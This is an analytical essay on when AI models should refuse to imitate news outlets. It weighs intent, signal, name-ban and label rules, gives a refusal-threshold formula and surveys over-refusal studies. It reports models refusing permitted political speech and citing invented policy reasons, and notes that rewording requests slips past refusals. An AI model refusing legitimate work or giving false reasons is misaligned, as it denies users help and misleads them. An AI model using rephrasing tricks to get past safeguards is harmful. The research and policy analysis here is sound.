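The intent rule assigns blame as most people would. A model refuses someone who wants a Kestrel bulletin "so that people pull their money out" and helps everyone with an honest purpose. Its weakness is that forgers don't have to state their purpose. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how much can depend on phrasing. They asked OpenAI's o3, which had been trained to refuse requests that seemed malicious, in two different ways for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It answered fully when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. In practice, an intent rule stops people who are careless or candid about their purpose, while others learn to reveal less.

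Under the signal rule, a model judges its output instead of the person who asked for it. It can compare a bulletin with the real channel's name, logo and layout much better than it can guess a stranger's motives, and honest users still get most of what they wanted. But an honest user may need the missing signal, for example in a lesson on spotting fake Kestrel bulletins, and a forger may be able to put it back in seconds. The model also still has to predict whether people it knows nothing about would mistake the output for the real thing.

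Supporters of the label rule can point out that forgers have other tools, so refusals mostly burden honest users. They would instead hold people responsible for what they publish. xAI's terms of service come close to this position. According to The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, xAI has no policy on disinformation as such, but tells users not to mislead people about "the nature and source of Outputs". Most models already take a similarly permissive approach to plain text. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) had ten models write posts supporting 540 fabricated claims. Eight never refused, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 2.4% of the time and Claude Opus 5 0.6%. The study measured refusals to support false claims, not refusals to impersonate anyone.

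The main objection to the label rule is that labels often disappear before a forgery reaches the people it could mislead. The rule also allows models to clone voices, the case where refusal does the most good.

### A test for when refusal is worthwhile

The best response depends on how often people request a given imitation in order to deceive, and on how much a refusal would achieve. For one kind of request, let *p* be the share that are deceptive, *r* the share of the harm that refusal prevents, *H* the average harm from a deceptive request and *B* the value that a legitimate user loses through a refusal. Here *r* is not the refusal rate, as it was in the earlier estimate of forgeries prevented. It also reflects whether the forger can get the missing part elsewhere. Refusal does more good than harm when

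*p* × *r* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

The left side is the harm that refusal avoids per request, and the right side is the value it destroys. Rearranging the inequality gives the share of deceptive requests above which a model should refuse:

*p** = *B* ÷ (*B* + *r* × *H*).

The numbers below are invented to show how the test works. The harm is the same in both columns because the bank report makes the same claim. The harm figure is an average over many forgeries that reach almost nobody and a few that do great damage.

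| | Version 2: one broadcaster's manner, in text | Version 5: the correspondent's cloned face and voice |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive share of requests (*p*) | 2% | 10% |
| Share of harm that refusal prevents (*r*) | 2% | 40% |
| Harm per deceptive request (*H*) | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Value lost per legitimate request (*B*) | £20 | £100 |
| Harm avoided per request | £4 | £400 |
| Value lost per request | £19.60 | £90 |
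| Refuse if the deceptive share exceeds | 9.1% | 2.4% |

Refusing version 2 does users about five times as much harm as it prevents, while refusing version 5 prevents more than four times as much harm as it does. Most of the difference comes from *r*, because text that sounds like it came from a newsroom is available almost anywhere. *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?* (2025) had 14 small models write fake headlines, using software that people can install on their own computers.

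Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists similar considerations, including the probability of harm, its severity and whether the user could easily get the same thing elsewhere. It says that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the result, while others are fine even if most senders mean harm. The threshold formula gives the same pattern. If refusal would prevent £1 million of harm per deceptive request and cost each honest user £1,000, a model should refuse when at least one request in 1,000 is deceptive. If refusal would prevent almost no harm, the threshold approaches 100%.

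Partial compliance may prevent less harm than refusal, but it also reduces the loss to honest users. Suppose a model answers a request for version 5 with an invented presenter on an invented channel. If this meets 70% of an honest user's needs, the user's loss falls from £100 to £30. Suppose it also prevents 35% of the harm instead of 40%, because some forgers will use the invented presenter. Per request, the model then prevents £350 of harm at a cost of £27, a net gain of £323, compared with £310 for refusal. Refusal would be better if more than about 12% of requests were deceptive, and making the video as requested would be better if fewer than about 0.85% were.

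These results depend heavily on guesses. If the average harm were £1,000 instead of £10,000, refusing version 5 would prevent £40 of harm per request and cost £90. Nobody has measured any of the four quantities for imitations of news outlets, but developers could estimate *p* by sampling requests and checking what later happened to the accounts that sent them.

The inequality also leaves out the correspondent's own claim over her face and voice, which doesn't depend on how many other requests are honest. And it counts every legitimate request as harmless, although a joke can spread beyond the group it was meant for, as the fake Guardian headline about David Lammy did. A user who isn't trying to fool anyone has little reason to restore a name that the model left out. Withholding a name in version 3 would therefore do almost nothing to stop forgers but could prevent some accidents, and anyone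 who really needs the name could add it in a few seconds.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

The test assumes that a model refuses exactly the requests its developer intends it to refuse, but real models refuse others too. The problem looks small on everyday requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and found refusal rates of 2.3% to 4.3%. Some of those refusals may have been appropriate.

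Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are a harder test. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent the classic collections of such requests to six commercial models in August 2026, and the models answered nearly all of them. Models did worse with biology in *RefusalBench* (2026), where they refused 20% of legitimate research prompts and only partly answered another 18%. GPT-5.5 refused legitimate prompts slightly more often than borderline ones (57.9% against 51.9%), so its refusals weren't a good guide to risk.

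Political speech is closer to imitating news outlets, because people often want text they can publish. In August and September 2025, The Future of Free Speech sent eight models 64 prompts on lawful but controversial subjects. It requested the arguments behind a view in 24 prompts and a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. The table shows how many of these requests five of the models accepted.

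| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% |

Three of these models always explained a view but sometimes refused to help a user post it. With 40 prompts, each sent once, a figure such as 58% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Companies had also become more permissive. Anthropic's overall acceptance rate rose from 36% in February 2024 to 73%, and Google's rose from 46% to 91%. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, published the think tank's summary of an earlier repeat, in which refusals fell from more than 40% of prompts to about 25%.

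Newer tests suggest that the problem persists. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models in March 2026 for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that tolerate such criticism, such as Chile and the UK, and 34% about countries that punish it, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where the laws punishing such criticism don't apply. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% about the tolerant countries and 59% about the others.

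Some models refused, citing a policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. So when a satirist is told that a spoof bulletin breaks a trademark policy, that reason may be invented. Developers that adopt a rule on imitation should publish it so that users can check the reasons they are given against it.

Jordan's results suggest that refusals depend more on whether the user wants usable material than on the subject. He rewrote 265 refused requests for things like instructions or text to send as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models consistently answered 263 of them. A fake bulletin is also usable material, so a new instruction to refuse imitations would probably make models too cautious in an area where they already refuse a lot of legitimate work. Yet most models readily wrote posts backing fabricated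 claims. The studies used different models and prompts, but together they suggest that refusals depend more on whether a subject sounds sensitive than on whether the material would deceive anyone.

### What research says about partial compliance

An altered answer improves on refusal only if people find it useful. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 Americans to imagine sending a chatbot various requests, some with a harmless motive and some with a malicious one, and then to rate answers ranging from flat refusal to full compliance. Participants rated flat refusals worst. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much, and the motive made almost no difference. The researchers also found that nine models rarely chose partial compliance. One reason may be that reward models, which score answers during training,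 often ranked it low.

The ratings measure satisfaction, not whether an answer was right. Participants liked full compliance best even when they were playing someone malicious. Partial compliance also raises a problem of honesty. Zheng and colleagues defined it as an answer that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, so users may not realise anything is missing. Under Anthropic's constitution, it is a fault to provide "a watered-down version of the task without telling the user why". Claude doesn't have to give its reasons, but it should make clear that it isn't doing everything the user asked.

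A model can easily disclose that it changed a bulletin, for example by adding one sentence saying that it used an invented channel. But the study offers less support for this version. The most similar option it tested was to decline openly and suggest something related, which participants liked less than the vague answers. They might prefer a finished bulletin with one change to a suggestion, but the study didn't test that.

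Yuan and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they trained models to behave differently. They built two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. One learned when to refuse. The other learned to give the most helpful answer that OpenAI's safety policy allowed, and during training each answer earned

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer earned nothing however helpful it was, and an unhelpful refusal earned little however safe. Human reviewers then compared the two on 2,000 real prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the second model's answers as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They also found the second model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first in 30%, with the rest tied. More recent work such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to keep refusals where they are but add explanations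 and constructive alternatives.

OpenAI was testing its own method, and it studied a different kind of harm. Leaving the details out of dangerous instructions makes them much less dangerous, because a reader may not be able to work out what is missing. But anyone can type a missing name into a fake text report, so leaving it out reduces the danger only a little. The results therefore probably apply better to cloned voices and realistic video than to text.

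### Seven hard cases

The table shows what a model would do if it followed each rule literally.

| Request | A. Name ban | B. Intent rule | C. Signal rule | D. Label rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film prop showing a real channel | Refuse | Make it | Use an invented channel | Make it and attach a credential |
| A media-literacy lesson on fake bulletins | Refuse | Make it | Use an invented channel, or mark the picture as an example | Make it with a label |
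| A phishing drill | Refuse | Refuse, because the drill has to deceive | Use an invented sender | Make it with a label, which spoils the drill |
| Satire about a real channel | Refuse | Make it | Alter the name, unless the story is obviously absurd | Make it with a label |
| An outlet's own staff drafting copy | Refuse | Help | Leave out the name and byline | Help |
| A true report under a false name | Refuse | Unclear, because only the source is false | Withhold the name | Make it with a label |
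| An invented outlet that resembles a real one | Allow | Allow, unless the user reveals a plan to deceive | Make the name more distinct | Make it with a label |

An invented channel is good enough for many films, but not for one about a real event that viewers remember seeing on a real channel. The signal rule hurts a student filmmaker with no editor more than a studio, which can add the correct logo itself. The model could make an exception for anyone who mentions a film, but Anthropic warns that some people use creative work as a shield.

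A better solution for the teacher is a model that shows Kestrel's real logo and layout with the word "EXAMPLE" in large letters across the middle. Pupils can still study the forgery, and cropping the word out would ruin the picture, although someone with a good image editor might remove it. The same mark would make a film prop useless, so no single kind of alteration can serve every user.

A phishing drill is a fake scam email that an employer sends to its own staff to see who clicks the link. It works by deceiving people, so the intent rule forbids it unless the rule exempts authorised deception. A model can't confirm authorisation from a user's word alone, but it has better evidence when a security company has built the drill software and told the model what the product is for. Anthropic lets its models treat a user's account as more plausible in this kind of context, and OpenAI said in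 its 2025 Model Spec that it aimed to give developers broad latitude. An authorised drill in the name of the employer's own IT department needs no one else's consent, but copying a real bank would require the bank's consent, so the model should use an invented bank.

Similar context helps when the user works for the outlet. If Kestrel runs a drafting tool for its newsroom, the model inside it should routinely write Kestrel bylines. If an ordinary chatbot declined to write one, a Kestrel journalist using it at home would lose only the few seconds it takes to type the name.

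Satire is only a limited problem for the signal rule, because the model can leave the real name on a bulletin if the story is too absurd to pass for Kestrel's own. The rule does restrict deadpan satire, which is meant to fool readers briefly. A satirist can still put the name back in text, but doing so in a video would take more work.

Imitating a trusted source can mislead readers even when the report is true. Suppose a clerk knows that her bank has stopped paying out, and wants the news to carry Kestrel's name because nobody would believe it from her. A rule against spreading falsehoods would allow this because the news is true. But readers would think that Kestrel's editors had checked the story and ruled out a mistake, such as a clerk misunderstanding a temporary fault. The model could help her more by drafting a tip for Kestrel's newsdesk, or by helping her write an account of what she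 saw under her own name.

The name ban doesn't cover a lookalike such as "Kestrel Newsdesk", because no outlet has that name. It wouldn't have covered the Denver Guardian for the same reason. The signal rule covers "Kestrel Newsdesk" if readers would connect it with the real broadcaster. If the model partially complies by inventing a substitute name, it should first check that the name doesn't belong to a real outlet or closely resemble one.

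### Proposed norms

The norms below are proposals, not a description of any developer's policy. They start from the signal rule, but also have the model refuse people who reveal a plan to deceive and allow it to provide real signals to users whose authority it has good reason to accept.

| Response | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Allow | Written style, references to a source, real names on work that nobody would take for the source's own, and work on a product that the source itself runs |
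| Alter | Realistic output that would pass for a source's own, when the user has given no purpose. Replace the signal, and tell the user |
| Ask | The real signal seems important to the task, and the answer would change what the model makes |
| Refuse | The user plans to deceive people without authority and at their expense, or wants a real person's face or voice cloned on a service that can't check consent |

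The best objection to allowing models to imitate style is that style alone can identify a source. For text, this objection has little practical force, because refusing would prevent little harm and would hinder students and writers. In video, the model should treat a channel's distinctive graphics and sound like a logo and alter them. The rule for text would need to change if an experiment that varied name and style separately showed that style alone misled many readers.

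A critic of altering names could cite the German experiment, in which people believed an invented news service almost as much as Tagesschau, and argue that replacing Kestrel with an invented channel might leave most of the deception intact. But that experiment used an unremarkable report, and the American headline studies suggest that a trusted name increases belief more when the claim is implausible. Changing the name also means that Kestrel no longer appears to vouch for a story it never saw. The model can invent the bank too, which would barely affect the screenplay and would remove the panic as well as the forgery.

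People can lie about their purpose, but asking is still useful if the answer determines the form of the output. Someone who claims to be a teacher gets a bulletin with "EXAMPLE" across it, which is suitable for a lesson but not for starting a bank run. A false answer also shifts some of the responsibility to the person who gave it, as Anthropic points out, and leaves a record that a company can use when deciding whether to close an account. Because the question adds a step for honest users, the model should ask only once, and only if the answer would change what it does.

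Refusing to clone voices hurts people with good reasons to clone one, such as a patient who is about to lose her own voice or a documentary maker with a signed agreement. They can use a specialised service that checks consent, and a general chatbot should tell them so when it declines. Refusing also does little against organised groups that run their own models. It is still worthwhile because it stops some unskilled forgers, and because a correspondent whose voice is cloned to announce that a bank has run out of money never agreed to that use.
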